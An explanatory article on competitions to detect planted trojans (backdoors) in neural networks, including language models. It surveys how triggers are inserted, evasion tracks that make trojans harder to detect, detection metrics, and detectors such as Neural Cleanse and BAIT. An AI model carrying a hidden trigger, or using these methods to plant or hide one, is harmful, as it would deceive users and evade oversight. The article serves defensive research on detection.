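# Neural trojan detection competitions and their measured detection rates

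## Planted trojans and the competitions to find them

A neural trojan is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a trained neural network. The network works normally until its input contains a particular pattern, phrase or feature (the trigger), and then it gives an output the attacker chose (the target). Many researchers use "backdoor" to mean the same thing. A network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and large networks have billions of them. Nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code, so a person who downloads a trained network has no simple way to check it for a trojan. Since 2020, a US intelligence research agency and several academic groups have run competitions to measure how well software can detect trojans.

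### The stop sign with a yellow square

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the field its standard example in *BadNets*. Their network finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and classifies them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. To plant the trojan, they copied some of the training photographs of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, and changed the label to "speed limit". They then trained the network in the usual way on both the unaltered and altered photographs. Because training adjusts the weights to reproduce the labels, the network learned to classify a plain stop sign as a stop sign and a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign.

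On photographs without the square, the trojaned network averaged 89.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a network without the trojan. It classified stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time. This is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that produce the target output. Gu and his co-authors also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

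A customer who tested this network on ordinary photographs would see an accuracy loss of less than one percentage point and would probably accept the network. Retraining on clean photographs does not reliably remove the trojan. Gu and colleagues adapted a similar trojaned network to Swedish traffic signs using only clean photographs, and its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

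The attacker does not need much poisoned data. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, the attack worked when altered images made up 10% of the training set. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the largest detection program, cites later attacks that succeeded by poisoning 0.005% of the data. The choice of trigger matters more. According to the program's page, IARPA's *TrojAI*, a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the trojan will go off by accident and make people suspicious. The attacker should also be able to produce it on demand. The page's example is a network that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, with a trojan that makes it treat anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

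### Things that look like trojans

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies it. The attacker looks for the alteration after training, in a network that nobody has tampered with, so Gu and his co-authors describe adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models. Trojans and adversarial examples can be very hard to tell apart from the outside. If a small patch on an image changes the network's output to another class, the patch may be a planted trigger, or it may exploit a weakness that nobody planted. Some attackers have made the distinction even harder by using adversarial patterns as their triggers.

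Detectors can also mistake ordinary errors for trojans, for example when a badly trained network regularly confuses two kinds of sign. Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout their program. The organisers tried to limit false positives by training their models to high accuracy and making the models as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, but the competing teams still had to build filters to remove them.

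In language models, a trojan can be confused with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse, because both may have the same effect. For the 2026 post *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues planted trojans in a few hundred language models and searched for prompts that would set off the harmful behaviour. A standard search method guided by the model's gradients found generic jailbreaks instead of the planted trigger. They also point out that a phrase such as "Respond Spanish:" works much like a trigger in any capable model, although nobody objects to its effect. A trojan is defined partly by someone having planted it on purpose, which a program given only the finished model cannot observe.

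### Ways to plant a trojan

An attacker can plant a trojan in a network's weights in several ways. One is to train a network from scratch on poisoned data, as in the stop-sign case. Fine-tuning takes less training, because the attacker starts with a network somebody else has trained and trains it a little further on poisoned data. The TrojAI organisers had in mind someone who downloads a popular public model, fine-tunes a trojan into it and uploads it again under a similar name. Weight editing avoids most of the training, because the attacker directly calculates a change to selected weights. Reese and colleagues describe one such technique, BadEdit, which treats part of a language model as a store of keys and values and rewrites the entries that link the trigger to the target. It needed 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and often reached an ASR near 100% on models of 1.5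 and 6 billion parameters (a parameter is roughly one weight).

The route into the weights and the kind of trigger together make up the insertion method. The competitions have used several kinds of trigger:

- A patch covers a small area of an image. In TrojAI's early rounds it was a coloured polygon on or near a traffic sign. Some patches worked on every class of sign, others only on one class, in one position or in one colour.
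- A blended pattern is mixed into the whole image, so there is no single spot to find.
- An image filter, such as a sepia tone, also changes the whole picture. It defeats detectors that look for a compact patch.
- A phrase sits somewhere in a text. One of TrojAI's was "mercury laboratory thermometer".
- A situation arises in a game or simulation. In one TrojAI game, a software agent crosses a grid to a green goal while avoiding lava. If it sees five lava squares in the shape of a cross, it heads into the lava instead.

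The lava cross is a fairly realistic trigger because it can appear during normal play. The attacker only has to arrange the scene, whereas a patch requires someone to alter the input.

Targets vary as much as triggers. A trojaned object detector may fail to report one particular zebra in a herd. In the first TrojAI round on large language models, the trigger phrase produced a fixed reply. This was too easy to detect, because a model that had learned the phrase would complete it when given the word "mercury". In a later set of models, the organisers planted a subtler behaviour, in which the model answers the user's question correctly and then advertises a fictional product. Some of the advertisements were new and fitted the question, so the model had learned more than a set of fixed advertisements.

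### The common contest design

Outside a contest, nobody can be sure which models contain trojans, so the organisers plant the trojans themselves and keep the list of which models have them. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) describes a tool that produces the large number of models they need. The user chooses the type of poisoning, network architecture, training settings and number of models, and the software poisons the data and trains the networks.

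An entrant in a detection contest writes a detector, a program that takes a model and returns a score for how likely it is to be trojaned. Besides the model, the detector usually gets some clean inputs, but never the trigger or an input that contains it. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, justify this on the practical grounds that only the attacker knows the trigger and that the natural use for a detector is to scan a library of shared models before anyone deploys them.

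### TrojAI

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI at a meeting for prospective contractors on 26 February 2019. Work began in 2020, and an extension in 2022 added more kinds of AI model and a second aim, mitigation, which means removing a trojan while keeping the model useful. The final report came out in January 2026.

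Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the contracted teams. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement and standards agency, ran the tests. A public leaderboard let outsiders enter, though Reese and colleagues had hoped for more engagement from the wider research community. In the program's threat model, its assumption about who attacks and what the defender can see, a customer receives a finished model from a third party and has had no control over its training.

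TrojAI ran as a series of contests called rounds, each with its own task and models. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists rounds from June 2020 to December 2024. The organisers normally split a round's models into three sets. They published the training set with labels so that teams could develop detectors, and kept the test set hidden for scoring the leaderboard. Teams could submit a new version roughly every twelve hours, so they could gradually fit their detectors to the test set by tracking their scores. The organisers kept a third set, the holdout set, hidden as well to reveal such overfitting. The June 2020 round had 1,000 training models and 100 in each hidden set. Later rounds released fewer training models, in some cases only one clean and one trojaned, because the organisers wanted detectors that did not depend on many labelled examples.

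Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs, and sent it to NIST, which ran it on the hidden models. Under the entry rules, NIST's *Submission*, the container ran in a virtual machine with no network connection, took one model at a time and output a single probability that the model was poisoned. A missing answer counted as 0.5. NIST also suppressed the detector's logs during the test so that they could not leak information about the hidden models. This arrangement was laborious for research teams, whose code often needs its author's help to run, but it kept people from studying the hidden models by eye and ensured that the score measured only the software's performance.

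The organisers built 19,264 models over the whole program, about half of them trojaned. The models' weights total about 3,260 gigabytes. The smallest models were networks of a few layers for cybersecurity tasks and games, and the largest were language models of up to 9 billion parameters. The totals below come from Reese and colleagues' counts for each dataset, including two datasets for mitigation.

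| Domain | Datasets | Models | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tasks with smaller language models | 6 | 6,882 | judging sentiment, answering questions |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 | recognising traffic signs |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 | spotting malicious PDF files or network traffic |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 | crossing a lava field, steering a simulated vehicle |
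| Object detection | 2 | 918 | locating objects in a photograph |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 | completing text, following instructions |

The number of hidden test models varied widely between rounds. A detector faced 504 in the March 2021 sentiment round and 12 in the April 2024 language-model round. The program thus tested detectors least on the kind of model that most people now use, mainly because of cost. Even the smaller large language models were too expensive to train from scratch, so the organisers fine-tuned all of theirs from public models. In other rounds they trained from scratch when they could, so that each network started from different random weights and a detector could not simply compare it with a known original.

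### The NeurIPS challenges and later contests

The Trojan Detection Challenge at the 2022 NeurIPS machine learning conference was meant to test whether trojans are inherently easy or hard to detect. Published detectors already did well on standard trojans, but theoretical work suggested that an attacker could make much harder ones. Mazeika and colleagues therefore made their trojans harder to detect by fine-tuning them into clean networks and penalising differences from clean networks during training. They built 8,000 image networks for the contest, with patches and blended patterns as triggers. The detection track used 3,000 of them, half trojaned. Two other tracks gave entrants networks known to be trojaned and asked for the target class or for the position and shape of the patch. In the fourth track, evasion, entrants had to plant trojans with an ASR above 97% that the organisers' baseline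 detectors would miss. A final round tested detectors on trojans made with one of the best evasion entries. The hosting site's list, CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), shows 175 participants for detection in 2022 and 66 for evasion.

The 2023 edition moved to language models and changed the task. Entrants already knew that the model was trojaned and what it would output when triggered, and they had to find the inputs that triggered it. According to Maloyan, Verma and colleagues' *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), the organisers planted 1,000 trojans in a single model, using 100 target strings with ten different triggers each. Entrants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to recover the triggers for the other 80. They could choose a model with 1.4 billion or 6.9 billion parameters, and an entry could use at most two days of computing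 on one high-end graphics processor, or the equivalent. The organisers' summary, NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), also describes a separate jailbreaking track, in which entrants tried to draw forbidden behaviour out of a model fine-tuned to avoid it, with no planted trigger.

Later contests have moved further towards language models and repair. The Anti-BAD Challenge (2025), an official competition of the IEEE SaTML 2026 conference, gives entrants language models that are known to be compromised. Its rules, *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, require entrants to suppress the trojan without the training data, knowledge of the trigger or a clean copy of the model. The rules define the score as the model's performance on clean inputs minus the remaining attack success rate.

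### What the design leaves out

A defender who holds the training data can search it for poisoned examples. TrojAI explored this only a little because it assumed a customer without access to the data. IARPA adds that the huge public datasets used to train modern models are impractical to secure or monitor, and Hughes and colleagues note that an attacker could delete the poisoned examples after training. TrojAI also left out trojans built into a network's architecture rather than its weights, because a buyer can compare the architecture with the published design. Detection scores also don't measure how well a defender can catch inputs containing a trigger as they arrive at a model already in use.

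A more awkward gap is that the organisers had no real attacks to copy. Reese and colleagues report that tests of models from public repositories with TrojAI's methods had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Researchers therefore created all the trojans in these contests by guessing what an attacker would do. Hughes and colleagues think that much of this guesswork is poor, at least for language models. Their own trojans, planted by inexpensive fine-tuning, changed accuracy on one test of truthfulness by between about −7.5 and +10 percentage points and made the models easier to jailbreak, so a careful developer might well reject such a model without suspecting a trojan.

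## What a detection score measures

Contest organisers reduce each detector's many scores to a single result. TrojAI and the 2022 NeurIPS challenge mainly used two metrics. AUROC measures how reliably a detector ranks trojaned models above clean ones, and cross-entropy measures how far its probabilities are from the true labels. The share of trojans a detector catches can differ greatly from its AUROC, so an AUROC of 0.9 does not mean that it catches 90% of them.

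### AUROC worked by hand

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Suppose a detector gives three trojaned models the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a trojaned model with a clean one. The trojaned models at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all three clean models, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of the three. The trojaned model scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

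This number does not tell a user which models to reject. For that the user needs a threshold, a score above which a model counts as trojaned. The share of clean models above the threshold is the false-alarm rate. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the example catches two trojaned models out of three and raises a false alarm on one clean model out of three. Other thresholds give other results:

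| Threshold | Trojaned models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.65 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The AUROC is 0.89 in every row. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", the curve of the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. For these six models, that area is also 8/9.

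Mazeika and colleagues call AUROC "threshold-free". It depends only on the order of a detector's scores, so contest organisers can compare detectors before anyone has decided how many false alarms are tolerable. If the detector in the example divided all its scores by ten, its AUROC would still be 0.89, but it would catch nothing at a threshold of 0.5. Someone who has downloaded a single model has no other models to rank it against, so they have to rely on a threshold that somebody chose earlier using different models.

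Two detectors with the same AUROC can also catch very different shares of trojaned models at the same false positive rate. Suppose detector A scores 80% of trojaned models above every clean model but cannot distinguish the other 20% from clean ones. Detector B scores 80% of clean models below every trojaned model but cannot distinguish the other 20% from trojaned ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.9, because they rank 80% of trojaned-clean pairs correctly and the remaining 20% at chance. If each threshold is set so that only 1% of clean models are flagged, detector A still catches about 80% of the trojaned models. Detector B catches 5%, because its threshold has to be above nearly all of the clean models that it confuses with trojaned ones.

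A very high AUROC limits how many trojaned models a detector can miss at a given false-alarm rate. If 1% of clean models score above the threshold, every trojaned model that the detector misses scores below all of that 1%, so at least 1% of its pairs with clean models are in the wrong order. The miss rate therefore cannot exceed (1 − AUROC) divided by the false-alarm rate. For an AUROC of 0.9 this limit is useless, since it allows a detector to miss every trojaned model at any false-alarm rate up to 10%. The winning detection entry in the 2022 NeurIPS challenge reached 0.9998, so it missed at most about 2% of the trojaned test networks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

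### Cross-entropy and what it took to beat a round

TrojAI began with a different formula. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), the program's call for proposals, chose cross-entropy, which it also calls the log score. The detector's output p is read as the probability that a model is trojaned. With y = 1 for a trojaned model and y = 0 for a clean one, the cost for that model is

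−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

If a detector assigns probability p to a model being trojaned, its cross-entropy loss is −ln p if the model is trojaned and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean. The detector's score is its average loss over all the hidden models, and lower is better.

If a detector gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of being trojaned, its cross-entropy loss is 2.30. The same output for a trojaned model gives a loss of 0.11, and an output of 0.5 gives 0.69 in either case. The loss for a wrong answer grows without limit as the detector becomes more confident. For a clean model, it is 4.61 at an output of 0.99, 6.91 at 0.999 and infinite at 1.

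Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so a detector gets the lowest expected loss by reporting the true probabilities. A detector that is right nine times out of ten has an average loss of 0.33 if it always reports 90% confidence, 0.47 if it always reports 99%, and 0.69 if it always reports 50%. A detector is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right.

The call set the goal for each stage halfway between guessing and a perfect score. With equal numbers of trojaned and clean models, an entrant who knows nothing does best by answering 0.5 every time, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.693. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), the notice that closed the first full round, defined success as a cross-entropy below half of that, 0.3465. A calibrated detector that gives only yes-or-no verdicts must be right about 89% of the time to reach this. The six-model detector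 above would miss the goal, because its cross-entropy is 0.46 despite an AUROC of 0.89.

Five entries met the 0.3465 criterion on the test set, and NIST then ran them on the 100 models of the holdout set. Three met it again, but the other two missed it, scoring 0.399 and 0.414, each with an AUROC of about 0.895. NIST concluded that the field as a whole had not overfitted the test set. That seems fair, although the margins of error were wide. For the two entries that missed, the 95% margins were about 0.12 either way, so neither was clearly worse than the criterion. One of the three successes, at 0.281, was not clearly better than it. The other two, both from one team, stayed below 0.3465 across the whole margin.

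### Clipped probabilities and the change to AUROC

Early TrojAI detectors often classified models correctly at a threshold of 0.5 but were badly calibrated. If a detector always reports 99.99% confidence and is wrong on 5 models out of 100, its 95 correct answers have almost no cross-entropy loss, but each error has a loss of 9.21. Its average loss is therefore 0.46, and it fails the round.

The easiest remedy was to clip the output, replacing anything above a ceiling with the ceiling and anything below a floor with the floor. If the same detector's output is clipped to between 0.05 and 0.95, each error adds a loss of 3.00 and each correct answer a loss of 0.05. Its average loss falls to 0.20 and it passes easily, although it still classifies every model the same way. Reese and colleagues recall that teams quickly learned to clip and spent significant time on calibration generally.

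Clipping was a reasonable correction, because a detector that is wrong one time in twenty has no grounds for claiming 99.99% confidence, and cross-entropy is designed to penalize such claims. But IARPA was funding better ways to find trojans, and the leaderboard partly measured how well teams had adjusted their final outputs. In the six-model example, dividing the scores by ten raises the cross-entropy from 0.46 to 1.40, twice as bad as guessing, but leaves the ranking of the models unchanged.

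The leaderboard had displayed other metrics from early on. NIST's *Results*, a guide to its columns, lists the Brier score and AUROC next to cross-entropy. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so the largest possible error is 1 and a single mistake has a limited effect on the average. The program eventually made AUROC its primary metric. Reese and his co-authors explain that AUROC summarises how well a detector separates trojaned from clean models without penalising poor calibration.

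The change from cross-entropy to AUROC made detection methods easier to compare but removed the incentive to produce scores that someone could act on. Under cross-entropy, entrants lost points if a score of 0.8 did not correspond to an 80% chance that the model contained a trojan. AUROC only requires a trojaned model's score to be higher than those of the clean models in the same test set, and the organisers compute the ranking after the detector has scored them all.

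### What twelve test models can show

Any of these metrics is less reliable when it is calculated from fewer models. The April 2024 round, TrojAI's first on large language models, had 12 hidden test models. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, the documentation for the round, states that half of them were trojaned, so there were six trojaned models and six clean ones.

A detector that produced random scores would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking all six trojaned models above all six clean ones, because there are 924 ways to choose six models from twelve and only one is correct. A perfect ranking on a single attempt is therefore good evidence that the detector does better than chance. The evidence is weaker with many submissions, since 50 random ones would have about a 5% chance of including at least one perfect ranking. The leaderboard's main table also showed only each team's best submission,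 and the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the detector's accuracy.

The same perfect result is weak evidence of how many trojans the detector would miss in future. A detector that misses 39% of trojans of this kind would still catch all six about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). So after zero misses in six, the true miss rate could be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence. The same limit applies to the false-alarm rate after six clean models and no alarms.

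Six trojaned and six clean models make 36 pairs, so AUROC moves in steps of almost 0.03. If five trojaned models rank at the top and the sixth ranks below every clean model, AUROC drops from 1.0 to 0.83.

The upper limit on the miss rate falls slowly as the number of test models grows. If a detector misses none of 50 trojaned models, its miss rate could still be as high as 5.8%. With 500, as in the test set of the 2022 NeurIPS challenge, it could be as high as 0.6%. To show that a false-alarm rate is below 1%, a detector has to process 299 clean models without a false alarm. TrojAI's largest hidden test set had 504 models, about 252 of them clean at the usual split, which was too few to show this even for a flawless detector. The organisers could have reached 299 by pooling that round's test and holdout sets.

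Computing time limited the size of test sets. The original plan gave a detector 24 hours for the whole set, which allowed about 15 minutes per model with 100 models and would have allowed a minute and a half with 1,000. In the April 2024 round, NIST allowed 30 minutes per model. At that rate, testing one submission on 299 clean and 299 trojaned language models could take more than 12 days on one machine.

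These calculations also make the generous assumption that the test models are a random sample of the models a user will meet. All 12 models in the April 2024 round were versions of one public model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The organisers fine-tuned half of them in full and half with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A detector could score perfectly on such a set by learning something specific to that base model or to trojans that give a fixed reply. NIST warns that leaderboard results apply only to the dataset tested and do not indicate a detection algorithm's general quality.

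### When trojans are rare

A user who runs a detector on a model wants to know how likely the model is to be trojaned. That probability depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, which is how common trojans are among such models.

A detector that catches 90% of trojaned models and raises a false alarm on 10% of clean ones can still be wrong about most of the models it flags if trojans are rare. Suppose 100 models in a library of 100,000 shared models are trojaned. The detector would flag 90 of them, along with 9,990 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 90 of its 10,080 alarms, about 0.9%, would be real.

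The problem is different for a buyer who already has strong grounds for suspicion, such as a breach of the supplier's systems. If the buyer puts the chance of a trojan at 50% before the scan, an alarm raises it to 90%. A clean scan lowers it only to 10%, because the detector misses one trojan in ten. Few people would trust a model with anything important at that level of risk.

The detector flags a trojaned model nine times as often as a clean one, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a trojan by nine. A clean scan divides those odds by nine.

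| Share of models trojaned before the scan | Chance of a trojan after an alarm | Chance of a trojan after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

The last row corresponds to the contests, where about half of the models are trojaned. An even split tests a detector efficiently because it yields as much evidence about misses as about false alarms. It also makes the detector look much better than it would in a model library. If a team has calibrated its detector on an evenly split set, an output of 0.9 there means a 90% probability that the model is trojaned, but in a library with one trojaned model in 1,000 the same output corresponds to a probability of 0.9%.

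The U.S. Army Research Office described six possible stages of TrojAI, and in three of them only 2% of the test models would be trojaned. An entrant could then score 0.098 on cross-entropy by answering 0.02 every time, so the goal for those stages was half that, 0.049. The program did not run these stages, which would have required entrants to find about 20 trojaned models among 1,000. The low proportion of trojaned models would have affected cross-entropy but not AUROC, which does not depend on it.

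### Detection at a low false-alarm rate

For someone scanning a large library of models, the most useful figure would be the share of trojans a detector catches when it flags very few clean models, such as one in 100 or one in 1,000. The main contests did not make this a standard result, and TrojAI's leaderboard had no column for it. The closest measure was FPR95, a secondary metric listed on *Tracks*, the rules page of the 2022 NeurIPS challenge. FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the trojaned networks, whereas someone scanning a library would need the catch rate at a fixed, low false-alarm rate. Mazeika and his co-authors give only AUROC for the detection track in their account of the results.

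The 2023 NeurIPS edition and the Anti-BAD Challenge could not have measured a false-alarm rate, because neither included clean models that a detector could wrongly flag.

Establishing the figure would also take many clean models. If one model in 1,000 is trojaned and the detector catches 90% of the trojans, its false-alarm rate must be below 0.09% for an alarm to be more likely right than wrong. Showing this at 95% confidence would require testing the detector on about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm, roughly a third of all the clean models that TrojAI's organisers built for the program.

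## Detectors that reconstruct the trigger

The first trigger inversion detectors can test a single model on its own, because they compare its output classes. For each class, the detector searches for a pattern that makes the model give that output, and it reports a trojan if one class is much easier to produce than the rest. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's contests, especially on the larger models of the later rounds. Trigger inversion also takes a lot of computing time.

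### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is based on the idea that a trojan gives the network a shortcut to the target class. Making a clean network classify every traffic sign as a speed-limit sign takes large changes to the images. If the network has a trojan that produces this result when it sees a yellow square, adding the square is enough. The smallest change that sends all images to the target class therefore cannot be larger than the trigger.

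The defender needs the network and some correctly labelled clean images. For each class, the program looks for a pattern Δ, which gives every pixel a colour, and a mask m, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. It combines them with a clean image x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. To test class y, the program searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

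ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over the clean images. Here f(x′) is the network's output, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss if the correct label were y, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values. The first term falls as more images land in class y, and the second falls as the mask shrinks. The program adjusts the weight λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still end up in class y. Because the mask's values can change by small amounts, the search can follow gradients, which show how a slight change to each value would raise or lower the total.

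The search produces one mask size per class. The program then takes the median size and each mask's distance from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD), and a mask's anomaly index is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant puts the index on the scale of standard deviations if the mask sizes are normally distributed. The program flags a class as a target if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

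Suppose a network that reads handwritten digits gives these results:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 60 | 82 | 55 | 48 | 12 | 52 | 63 | 58 | 66 | 71 |
| Anomaly index | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The median is 59 and the MAD is 7, so the index for class 4 is 47/10.38, or about 4.5. The program reports a trojan with class 4 as its target. Class 1 also has an index above 2, but its mask is unusually large, which only means the class is hard to reach.

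Wang, Yao and their co-authors tested six trojaned networks and their clean versions. The index was above 3 for every trojaned network and below 2 for every clean one. In a trojaned face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, the program flagged the real target and 23 unattacked classes. It still correctly identified the network as trojaned, but the defender would have had 24 candidate triggers to look through. An advantage of the method is that it gives the defender a candidate trigger to inspect, although the recovered pattern often differs from the planted one.

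### Shorter searches

Searching every class is slow. The face-recognition network took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours for all of them, on one graphics processor, and Wang, Yao and colleagues reported that a full scan of their most complicated networks takes up to 17 days. They cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping all the searches early, then finishing only those for the 100 most promising classes and another 100 chosen at random for comparison.

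ABS ("artificial brain stimulation") also dates from 2019. It sets one neuron at a time to a range of values and records the effect on the output. If raising a neuron's value pushes the output towards the same class for every image, that neuron may be part of a trojan. ABS then uses gradients to build an input pattern that activates the neuron. Reese and colleagues note that methods of this kind can locate the mechanism of an attack more precisely but need a lot of computation in large models.

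*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) describes K-Arm, a detector inspired by the bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose which slot machine to play next while still learning how well each one pays. K-Arm works on one class for a few steps and then chooses again. It favours classes whose masks are small or shrinking quickly, since a planted trigger is usually easier to optimise. The choice is partly random, so a class with a poor start can still be chosen later. In one TrojAI network, the mask for the real target stayed larger than many others until the fifth round, so a program that kept only the smallest masks after the first round would have dropped it. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse and was slightly more accurate.

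Reconstructing triggers takes even longer for object detectors, because the search has to cover pairs of classes and many positions in the image. Existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours per model in a TrojAI round that allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a method from the same team as K-Arm, reduced this to a few hundred seconds. It first picks a few likely pairs of classes, then keeps optimising only in the parts of the image where the model's confidence in the target has begun to rise.

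### Searching for words

A language model's input is a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token cannot change gradually, as a pixel's brightness can, so gradients give no direct way to move from one token to a better one.

PICCOLO replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for each word in the vocabulary. It rewrites the first stage of the model, which turns words into tokens, as a series of matrix multiplications, so that the model can process a mixture such as 60% "cinema" and 40% "theatre". If one word has a probability of 1, the rewritten model behaves exactly like the original. PICCOLO inserts the mixture into sample sentences and adjusts the probabilities by gradient until the model misclassifies the sentences.

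The words with the highest probabilities rarely add up to the exact trigger, whose length is unknown, and they may have a low ASR. PICCOLO therefore also checks whether the model's classification depends unusually strongly on any of these words, because trojaned models tend to be very sensitive to a few words of their triggers. Its developers tested it on 3,839 models, mostly from TrojAI, and Reese and colleagues give its AUROC as around 0.9.

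A search over mixtures can end with a little of every word in the vocabulary, which corresponds to no real trigger. DBS, from the same team, controls this with a setting called temperature. Two words with scores of 2 and 1 get probabilities of 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, but at 0.1 the first gets more than 99.99%. A low temperature therefore puts nearly all the probability on one word. If the temperature is low from the start, the search easily gets stuck on a word that has little effect, so DBS lowers it gradually to allow many words to be compared first.

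A detector has to exclude words that influence a classifier for good reasons, or it will report ordinary vocabulary as a trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes any competent model towards classifying a review as "positive".

### BAIT and the search for the target

A sentiment classifier has two or three outputs, and a detector can try each as the target, but the target in a chat model can be any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10³¹ possible seven-token targets. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues first tried to search for the trigger and target together. They planted a trojan in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and ran four search methods on it for 1,000 steps each. All four ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and target had a loss of 0.1.

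One method looks for the target text instead of the trigger. A language model generates each token based on the ones before it. During poisoning, the model is trained repeatedly on the same target text, so it learns the order of the target's tokens as well as the link from the trigger to the target. Given the first token of the target, the model tends to produce the rest, even when the prompt doesn't contain the trigger.

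Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. They assume that the trigger and target appear only in the poisoned examples and that the model has learned every token of the target about equally well. Let α be the probability that the triggered model gives the complete target, and let m be the target's length in tokens. With a large vocabulary, the lower bound on the probability of token t, given the target tokens before it, is close to α^((t+1)/m). For α = 0.8 and a target of ten tokens, this bound never falls below 0.78, even if only 1% of the training data was poisoned. The amount of poison hardly matters because clean responses almost never contain the target's wording, so the model learns how that wording continues almost entirely from the poisoned examples.

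BAIT turns this into a search:

1. Take 20 clean prompts and one token from the vocabulary, and put the token at the start of the response to every prompt.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. Calculate the entropy of this average, which measures how widely the probability is spread. If it is 1.0 or more, give up on this starting token. If it is 0.5 or less, add the most probable token to the response. In between, try the five most probable tokens, look one token further ahead, and keep the one with the most confident continuation.
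4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the response ends or reaches 20 tokens. The average probability of the chosen tokens is the Q-score.
5. Do this for every token in the vocabulary, and use the highest Q-score as the model's score. A score above 0.9 means that the model is trojaned.

Step 3 looks ahead because an average over 20 prompts is noisy. One of the test models had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A program that always took the most probable token would have continued with "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which has a Q-score of only 0.37. BAIT looked one token further and found that the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "We have" had 0.99. It therefore chose "have" and found the target.

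In the version that Reese and colleagues describe, Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on 125 language models. Three were OpenAI models that the team fine-tuned through the company's public interface. On the other 122, BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for the trigger and target together. The comparison somewhat overstates BAIT's advantage, because the team had to adapt the five methods to a task on which such searches barely converge.

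At the 0.9 threshold, the published results work out to one missed trojan in 61 trojaned models and one false alarm in 61 clean ones. These rates are impressive, but with so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7.5% at 95% confidence. The trojans were also very similar. The team made 110 of the 122 models itself, and all its trojaned models had a pair of trigger phrases and a fixed target text of 5 to 20 words. The published paper adds 28 more models, for a total of 153. Among them are four trojaned models made with other published attacks. BAIT caught all four, but narrowly, with scores between 0.912 and 0.944. The clean comparison models scored below 0.6.

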